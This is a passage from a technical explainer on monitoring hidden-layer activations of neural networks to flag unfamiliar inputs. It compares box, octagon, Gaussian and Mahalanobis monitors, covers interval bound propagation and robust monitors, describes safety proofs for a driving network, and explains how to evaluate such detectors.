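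Henzinger and colleagues compared octagons with boxes on the handwritten digits. Octagons on one layer took 121 seconds, while boxes on four layers took 2 seconds, detected more unfamiliar digits and raised fewer false alarms. This is good evidence that watching more layers was a better use of computation than adding pairwise constraints. But because the number of layers changed along with the shape, the comparison does not measure how much those constraints would add on the same layers. With the same layer and clusters, an octagon always lies inside the corresponding box, so it detects everything the box detects.

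They also tried balls, which take as little computation to check as boxes, but found them too coarse to be effective. A ball has the same radius in every direction, whereas neurons have different ranges.

### Zonotopes and polyhedra

A zonotope can lean in any direction instead of following the neurons' own axes. It consists of all vectors of the form

c + a₁g₁ + … + aₚgₚ,  with every aᵢ between −1 and 1,

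where c is the centre and the vectors g₁ to gₚ, called generators, set the directions and lengths of its sides. For the two neurons that always take equal values, the centre (0.5, 0.5) and the single generator (0.5, 0.5) describe the diagonal exactly.

Storing a zonotope takes d(p + 1) numbers. Checking a vector means determining whether suitable values a₁ to aₚ exist. In general, this requires solving a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that is comparatively slow to solve.

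Fitting a zonotope is also less straightforward than fitting a box. According to *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* (2019), any set has a tightest box and a tightest octagon, but this does not hold for zonotopes or convex polyhedra. For example, if three recorded vectors form a triangle, a zonotope containing them has to include more than the triangle, because zonotopes are symmetric about their centre. Adding a fourth corner can turn the triangle into three different parallelograms, none of which contains another, so the builder needs a further rule to choose between them.

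Polyhedra can combine any number of variables, while octagons combine two and intervals treat each variable separately (*Probabilistic Interval Analysis of Unreliable Programs*, 2024). *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) draws intervals and a polyhedron around the same points in the plane, and the intervals include many points outside the original set.

A finite list of vectors has a tightest polyhedron, the convex hull, which in the plane is the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points. Memory is the main obstacle, since *The Octagon Abstract Domain* reports that the amount needed for polyhedra in practice grows exponentially with the number of variables. A monitor can avoid storing the hull's faces by keeping the recorded vectors and solving a linear program for each new input, but it must then keep every vector that forms a corner of the hull.

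In a wide layer, the convex hull is also much too strict. The hull of a thousand recorded vectors has at most 999 dimensions. If the layer has 4,096 neurons that can vary freely, a new normal vector will almost certainly lie outside the hull, so nearly every normal input would cause a false alarm.

Even the tightest polyhedron fills the gap between two clusters, because a convex shape contains the straight line between any two of its points. Relations between neurons therefore do not remove the need for clustering. Wu and colleagues considered zonotopes and polyhedra but kept to boxes after a preliminary study, partly because the alternatives were more complex.

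### Recording which neurons are active together

Cheng and colleagues' 2018 on-off monitor instead replaces each neuron's value with 1 if it is above zero and 0 otherwise. For each class, it stores every pattern of bits that occurs among the correctly classified training images. The monitor warns about a new image if its pattern is not among those stored for the predicted class.

A pattern keeps combinations that a box ignores, but it discards the size of each value. Class A of the toy network has only the pattern 11, so the on-off monitor accepts every vector with two positive values, including (0.20, 0.24), which the box rejects.

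The number of possible patterns doubles with every neuron, so new normal images often produce patterns that the training data does not contain. The monitor can allow for this by also accepting patterns that differ from a stored one in a few bits. Cheng and colleagues tested several limits on handwritten digits and on a single traffic sign, the stop sign:

| Images | Bits allowed to differ | Images that triggered a warning | Share of those the network misclassified |
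|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% |
| Digits | 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% |
| Digits | 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% |
| Stop sign | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| Stop sign | 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% |
| Stop sign | 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| Stop sign | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

Allowing more bits to differ makes each warning more reliable, but the monitor misses more of the network's mistakes. The digit network misclassified 1.19% of the images. Based on the table, the monitor warned about roughly 69% of these mistakes when it required an exact match, 37% when it allowed one bit to differ, and 16% when it allowed two.

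A builder can estimate how often new images will have unseen patterns from the fraction of recorded images whose pattern no other recorded image shares. This works if the new image is exchangeable with the recorded ones, because it is then as likely as any of them to have a unique pattern. In a wide layer where neurons switch on and off fairly independently, almost every pattern is unique, so almost every normal image triggers a warning.

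### The memory limit at 84 neurons

The on-off monitor stores its patterns in a binary decision diagram, the structure later used to search the corners of a box. Checking a pattern takes at most one test per neuron, but building the diagram can take a lot of memory.

Henzinger and colleagues built the monitor for a layer of 40 neurons in 48 seconds, but ran out of their 8 GB of memory on a layer of 84, well below the limit of about 200 neurons mentioned earlier. Cheng and colleagues had also used a layer of 84 neurons, but watched only a quarter of them and built the monitor for only one class.

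The patterns themselves need little space. Storing 84 bits for each of 60,000 images takes 630 kilobytes, and even 4,096 bits per image take about 31 megabytes. Cheng and colleagues' 2023 tutorial describes a later monitor that stores the patterns as plain arrays and compares a new pattern with all of them in parallel on a graphics processor. The monitor can also count the differing bits directly, so the builder doesn't need to store additional patterns. This solves the memory problem, but wide layers still produce many unseen patterns.

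### Using more than one bit per neuron

*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) extends the method to two bits per neuron. Three thresholds divide each neuron's values into four intervals, coded 00, 01, 10 and 11 from lowest to highest.

Both earlier monitors are special cases. If the middle threshold is the lowest recorded value and the top threshold is the highest, every training input has the code 10 for every neuron, and storing that single pattern gives the fitted box. If the outer thresholds are infinitely far away, only the middle one matters, which gives the on-off monitor.

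Dividing each neuron's range into more intervals captures relations between neurons more precisely. For two neurons that always take equal values between 0 and 1, splitting each range at 0.5 produces four cells, of which the data occupy two. Four equal intervals per neuron produce sixteen cells, of which the data occupy four, so the accepted area falls from a half to a quarter. But over 40 neurons, the number of possible patterns rises from 2⁴⁰ to 4⁴⁰, so unseen patterns become more common.

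The number of differing bits also becomes less meaningful. The codes 01 and 10 stand for neighbouring intervals but differ in two bits, while 00 and 10 differ in one bit although another interval lies between them. Cheng and colleagues mention this loss of physical meaning as a limitation. The three-bit codes in the corner search avoid the problem because neighbouring intervals always differ in exactly one bit, but they need more variables in the diagram.

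### Rotating the box

A builder can also keep the box but change its axes. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the recorded vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. The builder expresses every vector in coordinates along these directions, called components, and fits a box to the transformed vectors.

Suppose two neurons have a correlation of 0.95, and we measure each in standard deviations from its average. The components are

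u = (n₁ + n₂)/√2  and  w = (n₁ − n₂)/√2,

with standard deviations of about 1.40 and 0.22. A rotated box that extends three standard deviations each way limits u to ±4.19 and w to ±0.67. It is long in the direction where the neurons rise together and narrow in the direction where they differ.

Mahalanobis distance uses the same components, but combines them into one number:

M = √( (u/1.40)² + (w/0.22)² ).

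For a whole layer, the general formula is M² = (v − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ), where μ is the average vector and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each neuron varies and how each pair varies together. A monitor that limits M accepts vectors inside an ellipse, or an ellipsoid in higher dimensions.

The table applies four rules to four vectors. One rule counts the neurons whose values lie within two standard deviations of their average, and the Gaussian monitors described below are based on this rule.

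| Vector (n₁, n₂) | Box, limits ±3 | Neurons within ±2 | Rotated box, limits ±3 standard deviations | Mahalanobis distance, limit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | accepts | 2 of 2 | accepts | 1.5, accepts |
| (1, −1) | accepts | 2 of 2 | rejects | 6.3, rejects |
| (2.9, 2.1) | accepts | 0 of 2 | accepts | 3.6, rejects |
| (3.1, 2.6) | rejects | 0 of 2 | accepts | 3.3, rejects |

The vector (1, −1) shows why it helps to model the relation between the neurons. Each value is ordinary on its own, but the two neurons almost never differ this much. Cheng and colleagues use a similar picture in their 2023 tutorial to explain why checking neurons one at a time is not enough. The last two vectors are near the edge of the normal region, where the disagreement is mainly because the rules have different shapes.

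### What happens to a rotated box in a wide layer

A rotated box has only 2d bounds, so it avoids the thousands of extra extremes that an octagon adds. However, the monitor must store d² numbers for the directions and do d² multiplications to convert each new vector. For 4,096 neurons, that is about 16.8 million of each.

Finding the components also requires enough data. If the builder records 1,000 vectors from a layer of 4,096 neurons, at least 3,097 components have no variation in the data. The rotated box then has zero width in those directions and rejects almost every new vector. The ranking argument does not apply here because the builder has chosen the axes to suit the recorded vectors. The builder can avoid this bias by finding the components on one part of the data and fitting the bounds on another.

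The usual way to reduce the number of components is to keep only those with the most variation, but that can discard the relation the monitor needs. In the two-neuron example, u has nearly all the variation. If the builder keeps only u, the vector (1, −1) has the value 0, in the middle of the range, so the monitor accepts it. One possible remedy is to set a limit on one more number, the length of the part of the vector that the discarded components represent.

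Rotating the box works best when the neurons have strong linear relations. If the normal activation vectors fill a ball, every rotated box is another cube around that ball, with just as much empty space.

### Estimating a Mahalanobis distance

Mahalanobis distance handles the ball well, and it also adds up small deviations across many neurons, which the box ignores. The main difficulty is estimating the covariance matrix, which has d(d + 1)/2 separate entries for d neurons, or 820 for 40 neurons and about 8.4 million for 4,096. Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc criticise the method for relying on too few observations in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*.

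If there are no more vectors than neurons, the estimated matrix has no inverse and the distance is undefined. Having slightly more vectors than neurons is not enough either. Suppose the values follow a Gaussian distribution and there are 912 recorded vectors, about as many as for one class of traffic signs. With 84 neurons, the squared distance of a vector from a new normal input is on average about 10% larger than that of a recorded one. With 800 neurons, it is about eight times as large, so a threshold set on the recorded vectors would reject almost every new input. Calibrating the threshold on held-out data restores the false-alarm rate, but the badly estimated directions still make it harder to separate normal inputs from unfamiliar ones.

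The ellipsoid also includes its own centre, where a wide layer may have no data. For 40 independent Gaussian neurons, typical normal vectors have a distance of about √40, or 6.3, from the centre. A vector with every neuron at its average has a distance of zero, so the monitor accepts it, although it is far from every recorded vector. This is one reason why even a detector that takes correlations into account can fail on black images in the way Müller and Hein observed.

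### Gaussian intervals and voting

It is also possible to keep separate intervals and change how the monitor combines them. In *Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks*, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues calculate each neuron's average μ and standard deviation σ for every class, and give it the interval

[μ − kσ, μ + kσ],

with k usually close to 2. Each neuron inside its interval counts as a vote for the input, and the monitor warns if the number of votes falls below a threshold.

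Voting is necessary because each of these intervals leaves out about 5% of its neuron's normal values. If 40 neurons varied independently, only 13% of normal inputs would have all of them within range. Allowing up to five violations would reduce the false-alarm rate to about 1.4%, and allowing six would reduce it to 0.3%. Real neurons tend to leave their ranges together, so the builder has to use data to set the number of allowed violations.

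One outlier has little effect on an average, so it stretches the interval less than it would stretch a fitted box. But the monitor can reject inputs that were used to build it, which a fitted box never does. It can also miss a very large deviation in a single neuron, because the deviation changes only one vote, whatever its size.

Voting is better at finding changes spread over many neurons. In the earlier example, an unfamiliar condition shifted each of 1,024 independent neurons by 0.31 standard deviations. With intervals of two standard deviations and a false-alarm rate of 1%, voting would detect about 20% of these inputs, compared with 2% for the box and 43% for the vector's squared length. Voting still ignores correlation, and accepts the vector (1, −1) with full votes.

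Hashemi and colleagues plotted the values of one randomly chosen neuron from each of several layers and found that most looked closer to a Gaussian distribution than a uniform one, though some did not fit well. Cheng and colleagues advise against relying on the Gaussian assumption and suggest Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance. It guarantees that at most 1/k² of the values lie more than k standard deviations from the mean. At three standard deviations, that limit is 11%, whereas a Gaussian distribution has 0.3% of its values beyond that distance. To guarantee that at most 1% of a neuron's values fall outside its interval, the interval would have to extend ten standard deviations each way, which would detect very little.

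In experiments by Hashemi and colleagues, the voting monitor mostly matched or outperformed the box monitor when their false-alarm rates were set to similar levels. Both the voting method and a single box ignore correlations between neurons, and only the clusters capture some of the dependence, although Hashemi and colleagues describe boxes as taking these correlations into account.

*Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2024) later combined the Gaussian approach with ideas from other monitors of hidden neurons, including the box monitor. A monitor with separate Gaussian intervals for each cluster can reject vectors in the gaps between clusters, but each average and standard deviation is then calculated from fewer vectors.

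### Limiting relations to small groups of neurons

The storage required for one class shows how quickly the relational methods grow:

| Method | Formula | 84 neurons | 4,096 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, or Gaussian intervals | 2d | 168 | 8,192 |
| Ten boxes | 20d | 1,680 | 81,920 |
| Mahalanobis distance | d + d(d + 1)/2 | 3,654 | 8.4 million |
| Rotated box with all components | d² + 2d | 7,224 | 16.8 million |
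| Octagon | 2d² | 14,112 | 33.6 million |

All of these are small enough for an ordinary computer when the monitor watches 84 neurons. With 4,096 neurons, the relational methods still fit in memory, but few builders have enough data to estimate millions of relations reliably.

In their earlier paper, Hashemi and colleagues suggested, as a next step, calculating Mahalanobis distances within small groups of neurons and combining the groups by voting. Dividing 4,096 neurons into 64 groups of 64 reduces the covariance entries from 8.4 million to about 133,000 in total, and a few hundred vectors are enough to estimate each group's matrix. The monitor would miss any relation between neurons in different groups, but grouping neurons that are strongly correlated in the recorded data could reduce this loss.

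## Combining the monitor with formal verification

A fitted box describes recorded data, while a propagated box contains the activation vectors of every input in a stated set. Chih-Hong Cheng and his co-workers combined them in two ways. They used propagation to build a monitor that tolerates small changes to its training inputs. They also used the fitted box as the starting point of a proof about the rest of the network, with the monitor checking during operation that the proof still applies.

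### Passing a box through a layer

Interval bound propagation computes a propagated box one layer at a time. It describes a box by its centre c and a list of half-widths r. If a layer has weights W and constants b, the tightest box around its weighted sums has

centre Wc + b,  half-widths |W| r,

where |W| is W with every minus sign removed. The signs disappear because each input can move up or down, and in the worst case every move pushes the sum the same way. ReLU never falls when its input rises, so the analysis simply applies it to the lower and upper bounds.

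Class B of the toy network includes the training input (0.7, 0.2), whose activation vector is (0.02, 0.33). Suppose each input value may change by up to 0.05. The weighted sum for n₁ can then change by up to (0.2 + 0.8) × 0.05 = 0.05, and the sum for n₂ by up to (0.3 + 0.6) × 0.05 = 0.045. The sums therefore lie in [−0.03, 0.07] and [0.285, 0.375], and ReLU turns the first interval into [0, 0.07]. The box [0, 0.07] × [0.285, 0.375] contains the activation vector of every such input.

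### Monitors that tolerate small changes

When Cheng used activation monitors on a laboratory race track, they raised too many false alarms. Slight changes in lighting over the day could cause them, and widening the monitors with extra validation images did not solve the problem. He considers even a 1% false-alarm rate unacceptable for autonomous driving.

His 2020 method replaces each recorded activation vector with a propagated box that covers every change of up to Δ in each input value. The monitor's box then encloses all these small boxes. For class A of the toy network and Δ = 0.05, the monitor's box grows from [0.30, 0.52] × [0.45, 0.51] to [0.25, 0.57] × [0.405, 0.555].

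In this one-layer example, the method gives each neuron a fixed margin equal to Δ times the sum of the neuron's absolute weights. Because the margin is calculated from the network's weights, the builder doesn't have to guess it. In deeper networks, the margin also depends on the training input, because a ReLU neuron that stays off passes on no change.

The same idea works for on-off patterns. If a neuron's interval includes the threshold between off and on, the monitor accepts both values for that neuron. A decision diagram can represent this by omitting the test for that neuron, so the extra patterns need not take up exponentially more space.

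Cheng proves that an input never triggers a warning if each of its values is within Δ of the corresponding value in some training input. A warning therefore means that no training input is that close. The proof does not guarantee that any unfamiliar input will trigger a warning.

For images, the guarantee covers only changes of up to Δ at each pixel, such as a slight uniform change in brightness. Moving the camera by one pixel can turn a dark pixel at the edge of an object into a bright one, a change far larger than a small Δ. Two photographs of the same road will rarely agree to within a small Δ at every pixel. If the monitor raises fewer false alarms on new photographs, this is probably due mostly to the general widening of the box.

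On the race track, the network computed waypoints for a vehicle from camera images. The best ordinary monitor raised false alarms on 0.62% of normal inputs, and the robust version reduced this to 0.125%. The robust version detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track roughly as well as the ordinary one. In their 2023 tutorial, Cheng and colleagues give ten images per second as a realistic speed for a driving system. At that speed, the ordinary monitor would raise a false alarm every 16 seconds on average and the robust one every 80 seconds, which is still a lot for a driver or a control system to handle.

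Cheng calls the evaluation preliminary. He also found monitors that had no false alarms but hardly ever gave a warning. A useful further test would be to widen an ordinary box until its false-alarm rate was also 0.125%, then compare how many unfamiliar scenes each monitor detected. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether propagation produces better margins than simple calibration.

### Why propagated boxes grow

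The robust monitor's margins can become very large in a deep network, because interval propagation discards the dependencies between neurons at every layer. For example, when a square with half-width r is rotated by 45 degrees, it stands on its corner and needs a larger box to enclose it. Each new coordinate is (x + y)/√2 or (x − y)/√2, so the box's half-width is 2r/√2, or √2 times r.

At the next layer, the analysis starts from the larger box and treats the points in its empty corners as possible values. Ten 45-degree rotations therefore widen the box by a factor of (√2)¹⁰ = 32. The true set stays the same size, and after ten rotations its sides are parallel to the axes again, so a box of the original size would contain it.

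Wide layers make this much worse. Suppose a layer of width d performs a random rotation, with a weight matrix drawn at random from all orthogonal matrices. Each row then has length 1 and its d entries have an average absolute value of about √(2/(πd)), so the half-widths grow by a factor of about

d × √(2/(πd)) = √(2d/π).

If each layer applies a random rotation, interval propagation multiplies the box's half-widths by about 8 per layer with 100 neurons and about 51 with 4,096. When every input value can change by 0.001, the propagated half-widths after each of three layers of 4,096 neurons are about 0.051, 2.6 and 133. Three rotations in a row are equivalent to one rotation, so the tightest box containing the third layer's possible values still has half-widths of about 0.051.

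Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, measure this excess with a ratio they call tightness, the width of the smallest possible box divided by the width of the propagated one. For two layers without ReLU, the two half-widths are

smallest possible: |W₂W₁| r,  propagated: |W₂| |W₁| r.

Positive and negative contributions can cancel before the signs are removed in the first formula, but not in the second. With random weights and 500 neurons between the layers, the tightness is about 0.056, so the propagated box is about 18 times too wide. Tightness falls in proportion to 1/√d as the layer width d grows, and exponentially with network depth. Mao and colleagues observed the same pattern in untrained ReLU networks.

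A fitted box avoids this problem because the builder records the values at the watched layer directly. For a robust monitor, Cheng's method allows the builder to start the changes at a later layer. The box then passes through fewer layers, but the guarantee covers changes of up to Δ in that layer's neurons rather than in the pixels.

### Limits that hold for every network

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) prove in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that no choice of weights can remove the excess completely, even for three points on a line. The points are −2, 0 and 2, and the network should give a positive output at 0 and a negative output at the other two. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so the largest regions that could all be classified correctly extend 1 to each side of each point.

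The function f(x) = 1 − |x| does this perfectly, and a network with two ReLU neurons can compute it as

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

For inputs between −r and r, interval analysis puts each ReLU term in [0, r] and therefore f in [1 − 2r, 1]. This lower bound is positive only if r is less than 0.5, although f is positive on all these inputs whenever r is below 1. The bound is loose because the analysis allows both terms to equal r at once, which would require x to be both r and −r.

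Interval analysis can prove radii above 0.5 for other networks, but there is no network for which it can prove every radius below 1. The output of a network that is correct on all these regions changes sign at −1 and 1, and it is continuous, so it must be zero at both points. Mirman and colleagues show that whenever a ReLU network gives the same output at two points, there is a smaller interval strictly between them for which interval analysis includes that output among the possible values. Here that output is zero, so there is some interval inside (−1, 1) on which the analysis cannot prove that the output is positive.

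This theorem rules out only a proof that covers all radii up to the very edge. Hwang and colleagues cite an earlier result that for any continuous function, some network has interval bounds as close to the true range as desired, so a suitable network exists for a radius of 0.99. They also prove that the interval bounds can match the true range exactly for networks that use a computer's rounded numbers. The argument about −1 and 1 does not apply to these networks, because a function on rounded numbers can jump from positive to negative without being zero.

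A stricter limit applies to networks with only one hidden layer. Given ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points, spaced 2 apart with alternating labels, interval analysis cannot prove that any such network is correct within a radius of α around every point. For a radius of 0.5, nine points are enough to make this proof impossible, even though a network with one hidden layer can classify all nine regions correctly.

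Mirman and colleagues think their theorems help explain why provably robust networks are so inaccurate. Hwang and colleagues report that the best of these networks reach less than 63% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with over 99% for ordinary ones. But suitable networks exist in principle, so the difficulty of finding them by training seems more likely to explain most of this gap.

### Training a network for tight bounds

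Training can make interval bounds much tighter by penalising a network for the worst output that its propagated box allows. Mao and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 in several ways. The table gives results for changes of up to 2/255 and 8/255 per pixel, or 2 and 8 steps on the usual 256-level brightness scale. PGD trains on deliberately disturbed images without using intervals. IBP propagates the whole region of permitted changes, and SABR propagates a smaller box within it.

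| Training method | Permitted change | Accuracy | Tightness | Images proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 81.2% | 0.001 | – |
| SABR | 2/255 | 75.6% | 0.182 | 57.7% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 63.0% | 0.803 | 51.3% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 69.3% | 0.007 | – |
| SABR | 8/255 | 48.2% | 0.950 | 31.2% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 42.2% | 0.977 | 31.0% |

A tightness of 0.001 means that the propagated box is a thousand times wider than necessary. Training with interval bound propagation (IBP) nearly removes the excess, but at a perturbation size of 2/255 it lowers accuracy by 18 percentage points compared with projected gradient descent (PGD) training.

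Accuracy falls because tight bounds restrict the weights. In a two-layer network without ReLU, the bounds are exact only if all paths from a given input to a given output have effects of the same sign. With d inputs, d outputs and no missing connections, training can then freely choose the signs of only 2d − 1 of the d² overall input-to-output effects, or 199 of 10,000 when d is 100.

Later work has improved this trade-off less than the published figures suggested. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) retuned four training methods with the same search procedure. Two older methods performed much better than reported, and all four gave broadly similar results at a perturbation radius of 8/255. They also found that researchers commonly tune settings on the test images. When they tuned on separate images instead, results were worse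 in every comparison.

Cheng suggests studying how to train networks that are easier to monitor. Training for tight bounds would make a robust monitor's box smaller, but box monitors are attractive partly because they don't require changing the network. Few builders would accept an 18-point loss of accuracy for a better monitor. If a network already needs proofs of robustness, though, the same training would tighten the boxes without a further loss of accuracy.

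### More precise analysis of larger networks

A builder can also keep the network and use a more precise analysis to compute the margins. DeepPoly, a widely used method, gives each neuron an interval, plus a lower and an upper bound written as weighted sums of earlier neurons. To bound a late neuron, it replaces these expressions layer by layer until only the network's inputs remain. Opposite contributions cancel, so DeepPoly would find the correct box for the ten rotations. It still loses precision at ReLU neurons whose interval includes zero, because a straight line can't match the ReLU's bend at zero.

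Relations make the analysis slower and use more memory. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) presents Neuton, a tool that turns short descriptions of such analyses into programs, so researchers can try new compromises between speed and precision. One of these, SkipPoly, matched DeepPoly's precision on all 32 networks tested and was at least as fast on half of them.

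Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) then sped up these programs with a tool called Scepter, described in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*. Much of the bookkeeping depends only on how the network's layers connect, so Scepter does it once and reuses the result for every set of inputs. On graphics processors, Scepter was on average 12 to 44 times faster than Neuton, depending on the method. It ran DeepPoly on a network with 13.6 million neurons, while the largest network completed by any other DeepPoly tool in the comparison had about 968,000.

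Robust monitors are well suited to this kind of reuse. The builder must analyse the same network once for every training input, or 60,000 times for the handwritten digits, but does this before deployment. Scepter computes the same bounds as the slower program, so it makes DeepPoly practical on larger networks but no more precise, and the resulting margins can still be too wide to be useful.

### Proving the later layers safe

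The second combination uses the ranges in a safety proof, which is why Cheng's team originally needed them. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) studies a network developed by Audi that computes a car's next waypoint and orientation from camera images. The team wanted to prove statements such as "if the road bends strongly to the right, the network never suggests steering strongly to the left".

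Nobody can write down which combinations of pixels show a road bending to the right, so Cheng and colleagues trained a small additional network, called a characterizer, to recognise the bend from the activation vector of a late layer. The whole network was too large to analyse, so they analysed only the characterizer and the layers after the watched one.

The verifier searches for a vector at the watched layer that the characterizer classifies as a right bend and for which the network outputs a command to steer far left. If no such vector exists, the network never outputs that command for an image that the characterizer classifies as a right bend. But a search over all possible vectors is likely to find one that no camera image could produce. Limiting the search by propagating all possible pixel values through the network does not help enough, because those values include images without any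 texture, which experts reject as irrelevant.

Cheng and colleagues therefore searched only the box fitted around the vectors recorded from training images. This is assume-guarantee reasoning, which proves a component safe under an assumption and relies on something else to ensure that the assumption holds. Here, the proof assumes that the vector is in the box, and the monitor checks this for every image. When the monitor accepts an image and the characterizer reports a right bend, the network cannot suggest steering far to the left.

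A completed proof also covers the unsupported corners of the box. If the monitor accepts an unfamiliar vector there, the network still cannot produce the forbidden output while the characterizer reports a right bend. But a loose box contains more vectors that might break the rule, so the proof is more likely to fail.

### Bounds on differences between neurons

The toy network shows how a single empty corner can spoil a proof. Suppose the builder wants to prove that every vector in class A's box makes the network predict A. The score for A minus the score for B is n₁ − 0.6 n₂, which must stay above zero. The lowest value in the box occurs where n₁ is 0.30 and n₂ is 0.51:

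0.30 − 0.6 × 0.51 = −0.006.

The proof fails even though none of the four recorded vectors is in that corner. The input (0.625, 0.533) from the earlier table is a real counterexample, because it reaches the corner and the network predicts B for it.

On the recorded vectors, n₂ is never more than 0.15 above n₁. If the builder adds this bound to the box, then

n₁ − 0.6 n₂ ≥ n₁ − 0.6 (n₁ + 0.15) = 0.4 n₁ − 0.09 ≥ 0.03,

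since n₁ is at least 0.30. The proof now succeeds. The monitor must also check the new bound, and it warns about the troublesome input because its two neurons differ by 0.206.

Cheng and colleagues found that a plain box was commonly too loose for useful proofs on the Audi network. In some cases they also recorded the lowest and highest difference between each neuron and the next one in the layer. For a layer of d neurons, this adds 2(d − 1) bounds to the box's 2d, for a total of 4d − 2. With 4,096 neurons, that is 16,382 bounds, compared with 33.6 million for an octagon. A graphics processor can compute all the differences in parallel.

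The extra bounds roughly double the upper limit on the false-alarm rate. For 84 neurons and 1,000 recorded inputs, the limit rises from 17% to 33%. The order of neurons in an ordinary layer is arbitrary, so neighbouring neurons have no special connection. Reordering them to put strongly correlated neurons next to each other would make the same number of bounds more informative.

Using data from a stretch of the German A9 motorway, Cheng and colleagues proved that the network would not suggest steering to the far left when the road bends to the right. They could not prove that it would never suggest driving straight on in the same situation. The verification method they used is exact for these later layers, so approximation error does not explain the failure. They suspect a weakness in the network, but the proof could also have failed because of activation vectors that no road image produces.

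### What the proof does not cover

The largest gap is in the characterizer, which may fail to detect that the road bends to the right. The proof does not cover such images, so the network may give any output for them. If γ is the probability that an image shows a right bend and the characterizer misses it, the claim holds with probability at least 1 − γ, because the network may still be correct on the missed images. For example, if 20% of images show a right bend and the characterizer misses 2% of those, γ is 0.4%. Reporting a bend where there is none does not weaken the guarantee.

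This probability has to be estimated from test images, so it is reliable only for similar images. The characterizer could misclassify a night scene even if the scene's vector lies inside the box. The monitor would then accept the scene, but the proof would not apply to it, even though the proof covers the whole box.

For some properties, a useful characterizer may not exist. Cheng and colleagues tried to recognise vehicles in adjacent lanes from the late layers, but did little better than chance. A network that computes only a waypoint needs little information about other lanes so close to its output. An earlier layer might still contain that information, but the proof would then have to cover more of the network.

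The proof also doesn't cover images that the monitor rejects, so the car needs another way to drive when a warning occurs. A high false-alarm rate would make it rely on that alternative much of the time. Widening the box reduces false alarms but makes the proof harder. In the toy network with the difference bound, the proof still succeeds when the box is widened to make the monitor robust to input changes of 0.03, with a lowest score difference of 0.005, but it fails at 0.05, where the lowest difference is −0.011.

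## Testing a monitor and comparing it with other detectors

Widening the boxes reduces false alarms but increases misses, and shrinking them does the reverse. A detection rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate, and a fair comparison between detectors holds one of the two fixed. The test inputs matter too, because a monitor on a digit classifier may flag photographs of animals but still miss an unusual digit.

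### Choosing the test data

A sound test uses separate parts of the normal data to fit the boxes, calibrate the threshold, and count false alarms. Testers should choose settings such as which layers to watch and how many clusters to use before that final count, because tuning them on the test images makes a monitor look better than it is.

The test also needs several kinds of unfamiliar input, because a monitor that detects one kind may miss another. *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that tunes and tests monitors and sorts the test inputs into the kinds below. The examples are for a network that reads handwritten digits.

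| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Noise | Digits with random specks |
| Perturbation | Digits with blur, rotation or inverted colours |
| Unseen environment | House numbers photographed in the street |
| Unseen object | Handwritten Japanese characters |
| New world | Photographs of animals and vehicles |
| Wrong prediction | Digits altered to mislead the network |

Unfamiliar inputs also differ in how closely they resemble the normal ones. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenOOD, a public benchmark that sorts these inputs into near and far. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, other collections of small object photographs count as near, while digits and textures count as far.

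Near inputs can be very hard to detect. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs with 1,000 classes, and *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) collects 655 images from its validation set that belong to none of them. The study paired eight networks with 21 detectors and set each detector to accept 95% of normal images. Every pairing also accepted at least 51% of the 655 images.

The results should also include a false-alarm rate for each class, which takes a lot of images. Azeem and colleagues' tool attaches a confidence interval to each measured rate p, which for n test inputs is about

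p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n).

A measured false-alarm rate of 5% is uncertain by 4.3 percentage points with 100 images and by 0.4 points with 10,000. The evaluator should also repeat the test with different numbers of watched neurons, resetting the threshold each time to give the same false-alarm rate. Otherwise, a monitor that watches more neurons may appear to detect more only because it warns more often.

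### FPR95 and AUROC

Most comparisons of detectors report FPR95, the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%. Normal inputs usually count as positive, so the tester sets the threshold to let 95% of them pass, and FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that also pass. This makes FPR95 the detector's miss rate when its false-alarm rate is 5%.

Henzinger and colleagues count a warning as positive, so their false positives are false alarms. FPR95, the false positive rate when 95% of positives are identified correctly, can depend heavily on which inputs count as positive. Suppose a monitor warns when an input's score exceeds a threshold, and scores follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for normal inputs, and mean 3 and standard deviation 2 for unfamiliar ones. If normal inputs count as positive, a threshold of 1.64 accepts 95% of them and 25% of unfamiliar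 inputs, so FPR95 is 25%. If unfamiliar inputs count as positive, the threshold must fall to −0.29 to catch 95% of them. The monitor then raises false alarms on 61% of normal inputs, so FPR95 is 61%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random normal one. It is 100% for perfect separation and 50% for guessing. In the example it is 91%, and it stays at 91% if we swap which group counts as positive and also reverse the direction of the score. Making only one of these changes gives 9%.

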